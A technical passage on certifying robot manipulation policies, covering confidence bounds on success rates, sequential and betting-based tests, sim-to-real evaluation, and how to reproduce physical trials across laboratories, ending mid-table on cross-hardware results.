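Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2023) note in *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* that the Clopper–Pearson lower bound on a success rate can't be improved without adding randomness to the calculation. Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues (2024), in *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?*, add a random number between 0 and 1 to the count of successes, which makes the bound slightly tighter on average. They tested a policy that pours ice from a red cup into a sink, in scenes with no other red object. It succeeded in 38 of 50 trials (76%), and their lower bound was 64.1%. With this method, two certifiers could get different bounds from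 the same results, so the Clopper–Pearson bound is better for a certificate.

A test at 95% confidence gives a robot that falls short of the required success rate at most a 5% chance of passing, but more than 5% of the robots that pass may still fall short. Suppose 100 robots apply, of which 90 succeed just under 90% of the time and ten succeed 95% of the time. In a 100-trial test for 90% success, about two of the 90 weak robots and about four of the ten good ones would pass, so a third of the certificates would be wrong. A certifier that expects many weak applicants should therefore require more than 95% confidence.

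### How often a good robot fails

The tote-and-bin arm passes only if the lower bound on its success rate is at least 90%. In 100 trials, it can fail at most four times and still pass, because five failures give a lower bound of 89.8%. An arm whose true success rate is 95% has only about a 44% chance of passing.

More trials help because the bound moves closer to the observed rate.

| Trials | Failures allowed | Chance of passing at a true rate of 95% | Chance of passing at a true rate of 97% |
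|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 0 | 23% | 41% |
| 50 | 1 | 28% | 56% |
| 100 | 4 | 44% | 82% |
| 200 | 12 | 80% | 99% |
| 300 | 21 | 95% | over 99% |

In every row, a robot with a true success rate below 90% has at most a 5% chance of passing. The extra trials mainly protect the manufacturer from having a good robot fail, so it may well want to pay for them. They help much less if the robot only just meets the requirement, since one with a true success rate of 92% passes the 300-trial test about 30% of the time.

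For unsafe events, the test has to show that the arm's rate is below 1%. If no events occur, this requires 0.99^n ≤ 0.05, which means at least 299 trials. A test plan that allows one event needs 473 trials, and one that allows two needs 628. An arm with a true rate of one unsafe event in 1,000 trials passes the 299-trial test 74% of the time and the 473-trial test 92% of the time. At one event in 200 trials, which is half the 1% limit, it passes 22% and 32% of the time.

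The same trials can serve both criteria. A plan for 473 trials with one unsafe event allowed would take about 16 hours, and an arm with a true success rate of 95% would pass the success criterion more than 99% of the time. Neither criterion needs a stricter confidence level, because the arm has to pass both. If its true performance falls short of either requirement, it has at most a 5% chance of passing that test, and so at most a 5% chance of being certified.

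Setting a minimum success rate for each of the 20 item types requires far more trials. Showing at least 80% success with one type takes 14 trials without a failure, or 280 for all 20 types. An arm that succeeds 95% of the time with every type has less than a one-in-a-million chance of completing all 280 without a failure. Allowing enough failures per type to give that arm a fair chance of passing raises the total to more than a thousand trials. The certifier could group similar items, or use simulation to find the weak types and run physical trials on those.

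Testing several versions and keeping the best weakens the bound too. Vincent and colleagues show this with a thought experiment about 100 identical policies. Their scores differ only by luck, so the best score overstates how good that policy is. If a manufacturer tests five versions and submits the one with the best bound, the real confidence can fall from 95% to 0.95^5, or 77%. To restore 95% confidence, each version would need 457 trials without an unsafe event instead of 299. It's simpler to choose a version first and then run new trials on that version alone.

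### Stopping when the result looks good

These numbers hold only if the tester fixed the number of trials in advance. Suppose the plan requires 299 trials with no unsafe event, but one occurs. The tester then extends the test to 473 trials, a test length that would have allowed one event if planned from the start. A robot with a true unsafe-event rate of 1% now has two opportunities to pass, and its total probability of passing is 7.6%.

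Checking after every trial is worse. Suppose the tester calculates the lower bound on the success rate after each trial, passes the robot as soon as the bound reaches 90%, and gives up after 100 trials. A robot whose true rate is just under 90% then passes about 11% of the time, and a longer limit would raise that figure. Each check has at most a 5% chance of wrongly passing the robot, but a lucky streak at any point is enough for it to pass. Vincent and colleagues warn that running trials until enough of them succeed breaks the guarantee, and they advise writing the sampling rule and the number of trials into a plan beforehand.

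Such a plan can waste trials when the answer is clear early. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) presents a sequential test, STEP, that lets a tester check the results after every trial. The tester sets a maximum number of trials, and the method divides the permitted 5% error among them. Testing stops early only if the evidence is strong enough for the share of the error allocated up to that point.

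STEP is a test that compares two policies. In one experiment, two versions of a towel-folding policy had success rates of 56% and 92% over 50 trials each. With the maximum set at 50 trials per version, STEP would have detected the difference after 19. A smaller difference can leave the test inconclusive. One of the VLA models Octo and OpenVLA put a carrot on a plate in 68% of trials and the other in 76%, and STEP was still inconclusive after 100 trials of each.

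### Betting against the claim

A second kind of sequential test needs no maximum. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, describe it as a game. The tester starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets against a particular value m of the true success rate. After trial t, the wealth M becomes

M_t = M_{t−1} × [1 + λ_t × (x_t − m)]

where x_t is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The stake λ_t may depend on earlier trials but not on trial t. The tester rules out m once the wealth reaches 1/0.05, or 20.

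For the tote-and-bin arm, m is 0.90. If the tester expects a true rate of about 95%, the stake that makes wealth grow fastest is 0.05/(0.90 × 0.10), or 0.556. Each success then multiplies the wealth by 1.056 and each failure halves it. A run might go like this:

| Trials so far | Failures so far | Wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 2.9 |
| 21 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 61 | 1 | 12.8 |
| 62 | 2 | 6.4 |
| 84 | 2 | 21.1 |

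After 84 trials the wealth is above 20, and the arm passes.

If the true rate is exactly 90%, the average multiplier per trial is 0.90 × 1.056 + 0.10 × 0.5 = 1, so the tester's wealth doesn't grow on average. If the true rate is lower, it shrinks on average. In both cases, Ville's inequality limits the chance that the wealth ever reaches 20 to at most one in twenty, however many trials are run. The tester can therefore check the wealth after every trial and stop at any point.

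This freedom can require more trials, since a fixed plan that allows two failures needs only 61. But an arm with a true success rate of 95% would pass after about 180 trials on average, though individual runs vary a lot, while a fixed plan needs 300 trials to pass it 95% of the time. If the arm's true rate is 92%, the wealth shrinks in most long runs because each failure halves it, so the tester should still decide when to give up.

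To get an interval, the tester plays the same game against every possible value of m at once. The values not yet ruled out after each trial form a series of intervals called a confidence sequence. With at least 95% probability, every interval in the series contains the true rate.

In betting terms, the 299-trial test for unsafe events is equivalent to staking everything on every episode being safe. Each safe episode multiplies the tester's wealth by 1/0.99, which takes it past 20 after 299 episodes. A single unsafe event leaves the tester with nothing. With a more cautious stake, suited to a true rate of one in 1,000, the tester needs 332 trials if no unsafe event occurs and 587 if one does.

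Testing by betting may be most useful to a certifier when a manufacturer reapplies. If a bad robot fails a fixed test and returns unchanged, a new test gives it another 5% chance of passing. With betting, the certifier can continue from the wealth left after the earlier trials, and the total risk of certifying a bad robot stays at 5%.

Some sequential tests accept partial credit. *Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026) uses a betting method for scores such as the share of subtasks a robot completed. On a set of published comparisons, the method needed about 70% fewer simulated episodes and roughly 40% fewer physical trials than a fixed plan. It suits a manufacturer choosing between versions, but it wouldn't replace the success criterion, because an arm that carried every item nine tenths of the way to the bin could average 90% on partial credit without placing any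 item in it.

### Assuming how large the gap is

The simplest way to use simulation is to assume a limit on how much worse the real robot can perform than the simulated one. Vincent and colleagues show that if the real failure rate exceeds the simulated one by at most α, then adding α to the upper bound on the simulated failure rate gives a valid upper bound for the real robot.

Suppose the tote-and-bin arm fails in 60 of 2,000 simulated episodes. The upper bound on its simulated failure rate is 3.7%. With an assumed gap of five points, the bound for the real arm is 8.7%, so the arm passes the 90% requirement without any physical trials. If the assumed gap is seven points, the bound rises to 10.7% and the arm fails the requirement.

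The certificate thus depends on someone choosing a value for the gap, which Vincent and colleagues acknowledge may be hard. If the real gap is ten points, the arm's true success rate is about 87% and the certificate is false, but further simulation would not reveal the error.

More simulation can make a bound less reliable when the simulator understates the failure rate. Suppose a policy fails 3% of the time in simulation and 6% of the time in reality, but the tester assumes no gap between the two. By their formula, a nominal 95% bound from 100 simulated episodes covers the real failure rate about 81% of the time, because the bound from so few episodes is loose enough to absorb some of the error. With 2,000 episodes, the bound settles close to 3% and almost never covers the real rate.

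Only physical trials can justify a value for the gap, so this method is best for early estimates or for showing how wrong a simulator would have to be to change the conclusion.

### Measuring the gap with paired trials

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, estimate the gap instead of assuming it. Their method, SureSim, runs some scenes both in reality and in simulation and many more in simulation only. The estimate is

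average of all simulated scores + average of (real score − simulated score) over the pairs

Suppose the tote-and-bin arm averages 94% over 1,000 simulated scenes. The testers also set up 60 of those scenes physically, and in those 60 the arm succeeds in 95% of the simulated attempts and 90% of the real ones. The correction is therefore −5 points, which lowers the 94% average to an estimate of 89%. SureSim then computes a confidence interval around the estimate using the betting method that Waudby-Smith and Ramdas describe.

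The tests used a Franka arm and about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, with 60 paired trials per interval. For a policy trained to pick up a tomato, the correlation between real and simulated scores was 0.72. Adding 700 simulations made the interval about 14% narrower than with physical trials alone, which saved more than 25% of the physical trials. For the VLA model π0, the correlation was 0.59 and the saving was over 20%. Without the one difficult starting position for π0, the correlation dropped to about zero and simulation saved no physical trials.

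The correction term's uncertainty depends on how much the difference between real and simulated scores varies from scene to scene. Running more simulations doesn't reduce this uncertainty. Simulation helps only if the difference varies less than the real scores do. If real and simulated scores vary equally, their correlation must be above 0.5.

This condition is hard to meet when the robot rarely fails. If the tote-and-bin arm fails in 5% of scenes both in reality and in simulation, the simulated arm has to fail in more than half of the scenes where the real one fails. Badithela and colleagues improve the match by running each simulated scene 20 times with small shifts and averaging the scores, but even a simulator with the right overall success rate may produce failures in different scenes from the real ones.

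A poor simulator makes the interval wider but not invalid. Validity depends on the testers choosing the paired scenes at random from the same collection as the other simulated scenes. If they pair only scenes that are easy to set up, the correction may be wrong for the rest. The experiments met this condition only approximately, because the extra simulated objects came from a public library and not from the collection of physical ones. Testers of the tote-and-bin arm can meet it more easily, because the arm's operating limits list just 20 item types and they can model each one.

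### Letting simulators choose the stakes

*Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (Chen and Weng, August 2026) gives simulation a smaller role. It builds on *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation* (Mahboob, Chen and Weng, 2026), which used bets to improve a single estimate of performance. The new method produces an interval.

Before each physical trial, a set of simulators predicts the average score and how much scores will vary. The method combines these predictions, giving more weight to simulators that predicted earlier trials well, and sets the stake against each possible value of m. The testers then run the trial, and only the real result changes the wealth.

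Wrong simulator predictions can keep a good arm from passing. In the worked run above, suppose the simulators predict 99% success but the arm's true rate is 95%. The stake becomes 1.0, so a success multiplies the wealth by 1.1 and a failure multiplies it by 0.1. One failure then wipes out the gains from 24 successes, and the arm fails about once in 20 trials, so the wealth shrinks in most long runs and the arm may never pass. Chen and Weng's weights would shift towards better simulators over time, if the collection has any. A bad arm's expected wealth still doesn't grow, because the game is fair at a true rate of 90% whatever the stake. The guarantee requires that the physical trials are independent draws from the work in question and that the tester sets each stake before seeing the result.

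The intervals were on average 51.6% narrower than those from the comparison methods. They were about 32% narrower with 30 trials or fewer and 10% narrower with ten or fewer. The experiments covered artificial data, a humanoid following movement commands, a mobile arm locating targets, and a four-legged robot recovering from a push. None tested a VLA model handling objects.

The saving for the tote-and-bin arm's success rate would probably be smaller. Several of the methods in the comparison are designed for any score between 0 and 1 and give loose bounds for pass/fail results. One of them, Hoeffding's inequality, gives a one-sided lower bound of about 73% after 20 successes in 20 trials, compared with 86% for the exact bound. The method is more useful for continuous measures, such as placement error or contact force, to which the exact bound doesn't apply.

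This method is the easiest of the three to defend in a certificate because a certifier can let the manufacturer supply the simulators without having to trust them.

### Why correlation is not a bound

The evidence for a simulator is often a correlation between success rates in simulation and on real robots. In *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions*, Zhang, Sha and colleagues (2025) built detailed simulations of a plush toy, a rope and a T-shaped block from videos and phone scans. They ran four kinds of policy, at several stages of training, in simulation and on a real arm. The correlation between simulated and real success rates was above 0.9 on each task, compared with 0.65 on the block and 0.24 on the rope for a standard simulator.

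A high correlation means that policies with higher simulated scores tend to have higher real scores, but it doesn't measure how far apart the two scores are. If every policy scored exactly 20 percentage points lower in reality, the correlation would still be 1.0, but a tote-and-bin arm that succeeds 95% of the time in simulation would succeed 75% of the time at work. Zhang and colleagues report that for some policies the simulator showed the right trend but the wrong success rate.

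Correlation also depends on which policies the researchers compare. Policies that range from nearly useless to nearly perfect give a high correlation even if each score is off by ten points, but a certifier has to distinguish 88% from 92%. Each success rate in the study comes from only 16 to 27 episodes, so even a perfect score in real-world trials would be consistent with a wide range of true success rates.

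This correlation also differs from the one SureSim requires, because Zhang and colleagues compare averages across policies, while SureSim compares individual scenes for one policy. A simulator can rank ten policies correctly and still not predict which scenes any of them will fail in. Developers can use such a simulator to choose which policy version to test, but they can use it to support a bound only with one of the methods above.

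### Failures too rare to test for

Performance level d, the usual grade for a protective stop, allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours. If each hour counts as a trial, showing this with 95% confidence in a test with no failures requires (1 − 0.000001)^n ≤ 0.05, or about three million hours (342 years). A hundred robots working around the clock would need almost three and a half years, and a single dangerous failure would raise the total to 4.7 million hours.

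Engineers can calculate a stop circuit's failure rate from its parts, but trials are the main evidence for a learned safety function, such as a VLA policy that has to notice a hand and stop.

Testers can shorten a test by staging dangerous situations instead of waiting for them to occur. If a hand enters the arm's path ten times an hour, one failure per million hours is equivalent to one missed hand in ten million entries. Demonstrating that rate takes 30 million staged entries without a miss. At one entry every ten seconds, around the clock, the test would last nine and a half years, and it would generally have to be repeated if the model's weights changed.

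Simulation can produce 30 million scenes quickly, but none of the three methods can use them to supply the missing evidence. Assuming a gap works only if the simulated and real miss rates are known to differ by less than one in ten million, and 300 clean physical trials rule out only miss rates of about 1% and above. SureSim's correction has the same uncertainty. With betting, even the largest stake multiplies the wealth by only about 1.0000001 per clean trial, so the method still needs 30 million physical trials.

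Trials can show much less. About 3,000 staged entries without a miss support a claim that the policy misses fewer than one hand in 1,000. At ten entries an hour, that still allows a miss every 100 hours. Such a policy may be worth having as an extra layer behind a certified scanner, but a certifier can't give it a performance level on this evidence. Formal checks like the one Corsi, Kim and Fox ran on their very small network can cover whole regions of inputs without counting trials, but they aren't feasible for a complete VLA model.

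### What the trials have to sample

Each of these bounds applies only to the mix of scenes the testers sampled. For example, the ice-pouring policy succeeded in 38 of 50 trials with no other red object in view, but in 4 of 50 with another red object present. The lower bounds, 64.1% and 3.5%, are both correct for their own scenes. If another red object appeared in one scene in ten, the overall success rate would be about 69% instead of 76%. Running more trials without another red object would not reveal this drop.

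For the tote-and-bin arm, the testers should therefore set up every scene that the computer draws from within the operating limits. If they skip awkward scenes, the certificate no longer covers them.

Each trial also needs a new scene. If 300 trials consist of 30 scenes repeated ten times each, and the scene mostly decides whether the arm succeeds, the test provides little more evidence than 30 trials would. Thirty successes in 30 trials are just enough to support a claim of 90% success, but a single scene in which the arm always fails would lower the bound to about 85%.

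Conditions can also drift during a long test. Vincent and colleagues give the example of the light changing at sunset. If lighting is part of the operating limits, the testers should vary it at random from trial to trial. Otherwise, morning and evening scenes come from different distributions and the calculation no longer applies.

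## Repeating physical trials on other robots and at other laboratories

To check the tote-and-bin arm's result, a second laboratory must rebuild the test with its own robot, cameras, lamps and goods. Small differences between the set-ups can change the success rate, and so can chance. No standard appears to prescribe how to repeat physical trials of a VLA model, so the procedure below is a proposal based on research groups' published methods.

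### A test bench for about $1,050

*VLA-REPLICA* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, May 2026) gives the most detailed instructions for reproducing a physical test set-up. The parts cost about $1,050 without a computer, including about $425 for the overhead camera, $216 for the test objects and $200 for the SO-101 arm. The arm stands at the open side of a photographer's light box, where three LED panels and a diffuser keep the light constant. A second camera is mounted on the arm's wrist. Someone who had never seen the benchmark built the set-up in under an hour.

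Testers align the overhead camera in two steps. First, software calculates the camera's position from a printed marker beside the arm, and the tester moves the camera until it is within about 1 centimetre and 1 degree of the target. The software then lays a reference photograph over the live picture, and the tester adjusts the camera until the two match. Testers use only the second step for the wrist camera.

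Huang and colleagues checked whether this care is necessary by switching off the box's lights in one test and moving the wrist camera 2 centimetres left in another. The table gives π0.5's success rates, each from 15 trials.

| Task | Standard set-up (%) | Lights off (%) | Wrist camera moved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold a towel | 100 | 73 | 40 |
| Put all the blocks in a box | 47 | 13 | 0 |
| Press a button a set number of times | 27 | 7 | 7 |

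A laboratory that mounted the camera 2 centimetres out of place could fail a good robot. ACT, the older method without a language model, was less sensitive to the camera's position on the towel task, where its success rate fell from 60% to 40%. It was much more sensitive to a change in lighting, which cut the rate to 7%.

A light box makes results easier to repeat, but it tests only one kind of light. The tote-and-bin arm's operating limits are 300 to 1,000 lux, so its testers should block out daylight, choose a random light level within that range for each trial, and set it with a dimmable lamp and a light meter.

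### The same command on differently built arms

People assemble SO-101 arms from 3D-printed parts and cheap motors. Each motor reports its position as a number from 0 to 4,095, but the same number can mean different joint angles on two arms. Huang and colleagues solve this with a calibration. The builder puts the arm in a standard L-shaped pose and records each motor's reading, a₀. The builder then turns every joint through its full travel and records the lowest and highest readings, a_min and a_max. For each joint,

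r = (a_max − a_min) / 2

a = a₀ + (r / 180) × u

where u is the policy's command, from −180 to 180, and a is the number that goes to the motor. Suppose one arm has a₀ = 2,048 and r = 1,024, and another has a₀ = 2,100 and r = 1,000. The command u = 45 sends 2,304 to the first motor and 2,350 to the second, and both joints move to the same angle.

This works only if the joints have nearly the same physical limits and the builder moves each joint all the way to them. If the second builder stops 40 steps short at both ends, r is 960 and the motor receives 2,340. The joint is then off by about 0.9 degrees, which shifts the end of a 30-centimetre arm by nearly 5 millimetres. In a small informal test, Huang and colleagues added random errors with a standard deviation of 5 degrees to the calibration, and π0.5 completed none of the three tasks in the table.

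A laboratory can mount an industrial arm at the wrong angle even if the arm was calibrated at the factory. Hwang, Seo and Won (2026), in *Robot-to-Robot Transfer of Public VLA Checkpoints*, turned a simulated arm's base frame by 15 degrees, and π0.5's successes fell from 108 to 25 out of 120. They then commanded six short test movements, measured where the arm went and calculated a correction to the commands. With the correction, π0.5 succeeded 110 times. The tote-and-bin testers could run a similar check in each laboratory by sending the arm to a few marked points on the table before the first trial.

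### Putting the objects back

The person who resets the scene can change the score without meaning to. In *RoboChallenge*, Yakefu, Xie and colleagues (2025) had three kinds of tester run the same models on two tasks. Testers who had collected the training data tried to reproduce its mix of scenes. Newcomers had only the written task description, and their results were less stable. The models' own developers got the best results, because they noticed where the robot tended to succeed and kept putting the object there, although the placements looked random.

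Yakefu and colleagues now overlay a photograph of the required starting scene on the live camera image, and testers move the objects until the two match. They report more stable results than even the experienced testers achieved. Huang and colleagues use the same method for their 90 test scenes.

Matching scenes to photographs has two weaknesses for certification. Developers can tune a policy to a fixed set of photographs, although Yakefu and colleagues have not seen this happen. A photograph from above also can't show items hidden under others in a full tote, so when items overlap, the instructions should also give the order in which the tester adds them.

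Repeating a trial doesn't always require an exact copy of the original setup. In *Benchmarking Real-World Robotic Manipulation through Stochastic Challenges*, Gläßer, Şikaroğlu and colleagues (2026) standardise how scenes are generated instead of the scenes themselves. Their software randomly chooses doors, drawers and objects for an IKEA shelf, and gives each arrangement a number that any laboratory can use to rebuild it. Two laboratories can run the same arrangements, or different ones from the same generator. A similar generator could produce scenes within the tote-and-bin arm's operating limits, with both laboratories buying the 20 item types from the same list.

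Test objects can also wear out during an evaluation. In *ArmnetBench v0.1* (2026), a test of policies on a set of low-cost arms, a carton and some velcro deteriorated, which may have changed how hard the tasks were. Testers should replace each object after a fixed number of trials and weigh the replacements.

### Who scores, and which trials count

A scorer who hopes for a pass may be generous with a doubtful placement. Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RoboColosseum*, therefore run two policies one after the other on the same scene and don't tell the evaluator which is which. A certification test has only one policy, so there is nothing to hide unless the testers add a second. They could use an older version with a known success rate, and run each trial like this:

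1. A computer draws the scene and secretly chooses the certified policy or the older one.
2. A tester sets up the scene, matches it to the photograph and declares it ready. Nobody touches it after that.
3. The robot runs until it finishes, runs out of time or has to be stopped.
4. A second person scores the video against written criteria, without knowing which policy ran or how many trials have succeeded so far.

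Testing the older policy requires extra trials, but it also provides a control. If its success rate differs clearly between two laboratories, their set-ups probably differ. In *RoboDojo*, expert operators steered the robots by hand through the same tasks, which suggests another control. If a person can't complete a scene with the laboratory's arm, the set-up may be at fault.

The rules for discarding a trial need just as much care. With 100 trials, the tote-and-bin arm passes with four failures and fails with five, so one discarded failure can decide the result. Testers should decide whether to discard a trial by what went wrong in it, regardless of whether the robot succeeded. *ArmnetBench v0.1* excludes two episodes because a person reset the scene wrongly, which is reasonable if the testers check successful episodes for the same mistake. Nguyen and colleagues let evaluators stop a robot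 that is about to damage something and count that trial as a failure. When they abandoned a task altogether for safety, they scored its remaining trials as zero.

In certification testing, the laboratory should count a fault in the certified configuration, such as an overheated gripper, as a failure. It may repeat a trial with the same scene if the fault was in the laboratory's equipment, such as a broken lamp. The report should list every discarded trial with its video.

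### The second site's results, task by task

Huang and colleagues built a second copy of their bench at another location, using a separate arm, cameras and light box of the same types. A newcomer assembled it from the instructions. The team ran four policies on the ten standard tasks at both sites. Each cell gives the success rate from 15 trials at the first site, followed by the rate from five trials at the second.

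| Task | ACT (%) | SmolVLA (%) | π0 (%) | π0.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bread on plate | 33 → 40 | 80 → 60 | 67 → 80 | 80 → 80 |
| Bowl on coaster | 7 → 0 | 20 → 40 | 67 → 60 | 87 → 100 |
| Stack blocks | 0 → 0 | 27 → 0 | 0 → 20 | 33 → 60 |
| Blocks into box | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 47 → 40 |
| Fold towel | 60 → 60 | 73 → 80 | 67 → 60 | 100 → 80 |
| Open oven | 33 → 40 | 33 → 40 | 20 → 20 | 53 → 40 |
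| Erase whiteboard | 20 → 20 | 20 → 20 | 33 → 20 | 33 → 40 |
| Shake pepper | 27 → 40 | 0 → 0 | 27 → 20 | 33 → 40 |
| Lift bowl | 33 → 20 | 20 → 20 | 20 → 20 | 40 → 40 |
| Press button | 0 → 0 | 20 → 20 | 20 → 20 | 27 → 20 |
| Average | 21 → 22 | 29 → 28 | 32 → 32 | 53 → 54 |

On eight further tasks with changed objects or requirements, the averages agreed to within about three points.

Five trials provide very little information about the success rate on a single task. At 95% confidence, five successes out of five are compatible with any true rate above 55%, and five failures with any rate below 45%. The drop from 100% to 80% for π0.5 on the towel task comes from one failed attempt.

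The averages are more informative because each covers 50 trials at the second site. A gross mistake, such as a wrong calibration, would have shown up in them. The sites could still differ moderately, since the 95% interval for the difference in π0.5's average extends about 15 points in either direction. The near-perfect match is also partly luck. At the first site, the average varied between rounds of 50 trials with a standard deviation of three to eight points, so another round there would usually have matched less closely than the second site did.

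This is encouraging evidence that a newcomer can copy the bench. But the same research group ran both sites, and Huang and colleagues say measuring variation between sites will take more laboratories and repeated trials.

### Central, distributed and automated testing

Instead of copying a bench, Yakefu and colleagues keep ten robots of four types at a central site and let developers use them over the internet. The developer's model runs on the developer's own computer, receives camera images and sends back movements. Nobody has to install unfamiliar software, and every model is tested on the same robots by the same testers. However, Yakefu and colleagues cannot check which model is running, or even whether a person is steering. A certifier could fix this by having the manufacturer deliver the certified computer and checking the hash of the weights on it, but trials at a single site still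 couldn't reveal that site's bias.

*RoboArena* (2025) spread the trials over seven academic institutions. According to Nguyen and colleagues, each evaluator chooses the tasks and surroundings and compares two anonymous policies back to back. Both policies in a pair face the same light and table, so differences between sites largely cancel out. The ranking from 612 of these comparisons matched that of a much more exhaustive evaluation more closely than a conventional test at one site did.

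Nguyen and colleagues extended the idea to 124 sites and 5,699 comparisons. When they split the sites at random into two halves and ranked the models separately in each, the two rankings agreed on about 85% of pairs for two types of robot. For the SO-101, they agreed on only 59%, where chance would give 50%. Distributed testing covers far more surroundings than any laboratory could, but it mostly shows which model is better. The tote-and-bin certificate requires an absolute success rate under stated conditions, and a comparison cancels the site effects that a certifier would want to measure.

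AutoEval, from 2025, aims to run trials without a human operator. An automated station can run overnight and avoids an operator's bias towards placing objects in certain spots. But software must reset the scene and judge success, and a mistake in either could affect every trial in the same way. Huang and colleagues list only four tasks for AutoEval and rate it as hard to reproduce elsewhere. Automation would suit the tote-and-bin arm's simpler scenes if people checked a random sample of the videos.

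A scheme can also standardise the objects or apparatus and leave the choice of robot open. ManipulationNet (2026) does this with shared physical tasks, and NIST does it with assembly task boards, which are easy to replace if damaged. Huang and colleagues object that ManipulationNet needs expensive hardware and takes a lot of work to reproduce. The apparatus for the tote-and-bin arm is cheap, so a certifier could ship each laboratory a sealed kit with the tote, the bins, the goods and a camera bracket.

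### How often honest laboratories disagree

Two laboratories can follow the same procedure perfectly and still reach opposite verdicts. The arm with a true success rate of 95% passes the 100-trial test 44% of the time. The chance that one laboratory passes it and the other fails it is

2 × 0.44 × 0.56 = 0.49

so their verdicts differ in about 49% of cases. One laboratory might record four failures and the other six. The first issues a pass and the second a fail, although the success rates, 96% and 94%, are compatible with each other.

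| Trials in each laboratory | Chance that the arm passes | Chance that two verdicts differ |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 28% | 40% |
| 100 | 44% | 49% |
| 200 | 80% | 32% |
| 300 | 95% | 10% |

The two laboratories disagree less often on the 50-trial test than on the 100-trial test only because both usually fail the arm on the shorter one. Agreement between verdicts is therefore a poor measure of a test's quality, and laboratories should compare success rates instead.

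When laboratories can disagree, manufacturers can also try several until one passes their robot. A robot just below the requirement has up to a 5% chance of passing in one laboratory, but up to a 14% chance of passing in at least one of three. Requiring a pass in all three would be too strict, since the good arm would pass all three only about 9% of the time with 100 trials in each. It is better to combine the three sets of 100 trials and apply the 300-trial rule, which allows 21 failures in total. The good arm then passes 95% of the time.

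### Rounding to a shared grid

Weng and colleagues propose changing the test so that two runs usually give exactly the same answer. Their example is the ISO 9283 positioning test, in which a robot repeatedly moves its hand away from a reference point and back. The results were consistent on an industrial arm but not on a humanoid that has to balance while it reaches. The standard recommends 20 to 50 measurements per point, but the humanoid's averages varied across 200 runs even with 700 measurements per run.

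In their remedy, each laboratory first measures until its average is within 0.1 millimetres of the true value with 95% probability, according to a formula that accounts for the observed scatter. It then rounds the average to a grid that both laboratories agreed on beforehand, with cells about 0.19 millimetres wide in this case. If one laboratory's average is 1.02 millimetres and the other's is 1.09, both values fall in the cell from 0.95 to 1.14, and both laboratories report its midpoint, 1.045.

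On the humanoid, this took about 600 measurements per run, and 196 of 200 repeat runs gave the same answer as the first. The tradeoff is a coarser result, which may be off by almost 0.2 millimetres.

Weng and colleagues' claim that two runs will agree at least 90% of the time can't hold for every robot on a fixed grid. If the true value lies on the boundary between two cells, two laboratories' results will fall on different sides about half the time, however carefully they measure. *Repeatable and Reliable Efforts of Accelerated Risk Assessment in Robot Testing* (Capito, Castillo and Weng, 2024) describes a version that places the grid at random. If both laboratories use the same random placement, two results a distance d apart fall into different cells with probability d/α, for cells of width α > d. Agreement in 90% of cases then requires cells about ten times as wide as the typical gap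 between the laboratories' results.

Rounding is useful for reported measurements, such as placement error or stopping distance. It helps much less with the verdict on the tote-and-bin arm, because the pass mark is fixed. Laboratories will keep reaching different verdicts on an arm whose results fall close to that mark unless they pool their trials.

### An interlaboratory study

Pooling results across laboratories assumes that they are all measuring the same thing. An interlaboratory study tests this assumption by having several laboratories apply one method to the same product. No published study appears to have done so for a VLA model with enough trials to separate variation within laboratories from variation between them.

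Gläßer and colleagues come closest. They give the variance of a robot's average score as

(S + N/J) / K

where K is the number of scenes, J is the number of attempts at each scene, S is the variation in difficulty between scenes and N is the random variation between attempts. More attempts at the same scenes reduce only the second term, while more scenes reduce both. If two robots run the same scenes, the shared difficulty cancels out of the comparison. But they tested one robot in each of two laboratories, so a difference between the scores could come from either the robot or the laboratory.

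A study of the tote-and-bin arm would keep the certified configuration the same and vary the laboratory. Suppose six laboratories each run the same 100 scenes twice, which takes nearly seven hours of trials per laboratory. The repeated attempts show how much results vary by chance. If the two attempts give different verdicts in 6% of scenes, the variance of one attempt is half of that, 0.03, and the variance of a laboratory's average over 200 attempts is 0.03/200 = 0.00015. Chance alone should therefore give the laboratories' success rates a standard deviation of about 1.2 percentage points.

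Now suppose the rates are 96, 95, 95, 94, 94 and 87%. Their standard deviation is 3.3 points, a variance of 0.00107. Subtracting the variance due to chance leaves 0.00092 for differences between laboratories, which is a standard deviation of about 3 points.

Nearly all of that spread comes from the sixth laboratory. Without it, the spread is 0.8 points, less than expected from chance alone. The organisers should look for a cause, such as a tilted camera or an old batch of cartons, correct it and repeat that laboratory's trials. If they find no cause, they must keep the result, because dropping it would make the method look more reproducible than it is.

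Because results differ by 3 points between laboratories, a single laboratory's result would still have an uncertainty of about 3 points even after thousands of trials. Averaging the results of all six reduces the uncertainty to about 1.3 points. Six laboratories give only a rough estimate of how much laboratories differ, so a certifier should treat the 3-point figure as provisional.

Testers use the shared scenes to compare laboratories. They still need a new scene in each trial to estimate the arm's success rate across its operating limits.

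Differences between individual robots can look like differences between laboratories. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) points out that robots of the same model vary in their hardware and calibration, and it evaluates on two robots that supplied none of the training data. In the interlaboratory study, two laboratories could swap arms and repeat their trials. If the low score moves with the arm, the manufacturer has a production problem, but if the same laboratory still gets the low score with the other arm, the problem is in that laboratory's set-up.

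### What a result on one robot model implies for another

A different model of arm or gripper is a much larger change. Hwang and colleagues ran five VLA models in simulation, keeping each model's weights and the tasks the same and changing only the hardware. The numbers are successes out of 120.

| Model | Original Panda arm and gripper | UR5e arm, original gripper | Original arm, 2FG7 gripper |
|---|---|---|---|
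| π0.5 | 108 | 88 | 11 |
| X-VLA | 116 | 106 | 3 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 113 | 99 | 14 |
| τ0-VLA | 116 | 98 | 15 |
| OpenVLA | 96 | 37 | 3 |

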